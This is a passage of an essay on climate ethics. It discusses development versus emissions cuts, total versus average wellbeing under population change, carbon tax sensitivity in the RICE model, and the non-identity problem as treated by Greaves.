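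Schelling's argument therefore gives good reason to spend money on clinics and electricity in the poorest countries, but little reason for rich countries to keep emitting, because they can cut emissions without slowing growth in Niger. *Utilitarian benchmarks for emissions and pledges promote equity, climate and development* (Budolfson, Anthoff and colleagues, 2021) compared a plan that maximises total wellbeing with one that minimises the cost of cutting emissions. The first plan was better for human development and equity. It also led to a lower peak temperature, because its emissions cuts did less harm to human development.

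### How many people, and which ones

The value of catch-up also depends on whether we care about average or total wellbeing. Because catch-up tends to lower birth rates, the full-convergence scenario by Chancel and colleagues has 9.4 billion people in 2100 instead of 10.2 billion. This smaller population is a loss in itself only if we care about the total. In that case, if a year of life is worth about 4 in the more populous world, it must be worth at least 0.34 more in the smaller one to make up for the missing lives. Complete convergence adds 1.34 compared with today, so it would probably be enough unless the more populous world also caught up most of the way.

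Population growth also makes climate policy more valuable on the total view, because more people will suffer from the same warming. In RICE, each extra 0.1 percentage point of yearly population growth raises the near-term carbon tax by about 7 per cent.

Both views have awkward consequences. Adding up wellbeing implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Averaging it implies that adding a miserable life can improve the world if everyone else is even more miserable. Fleurbaey and Zuber discuss a compromise that counts only wellbeing above a critical level, but it can rank a large population with modestly good lives below a small one with terrible lives.

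Climate policy also changes who is born, because it affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. After a few generations, the cooler world would contain different people from the hotter one. Someone born in the hotter world could not complain that they would have been better off in the cooler one, because they would never have existed there.

Greaves (2017), in *Climate change and optimum population*, treats which particular people exist as morally irrelevant when comparing populations. On this approach, a world where people live to 82 is better than one where they live to 80, other things equal, even if no individual exists in both. Such cases are harder for anyone who thinks an action can be wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off.

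But it does not apply to many of the people whom warming will kill this century, because they are already alive. Heat kills mainly older people, and someone who is 75 in 2100 was born in 2025.
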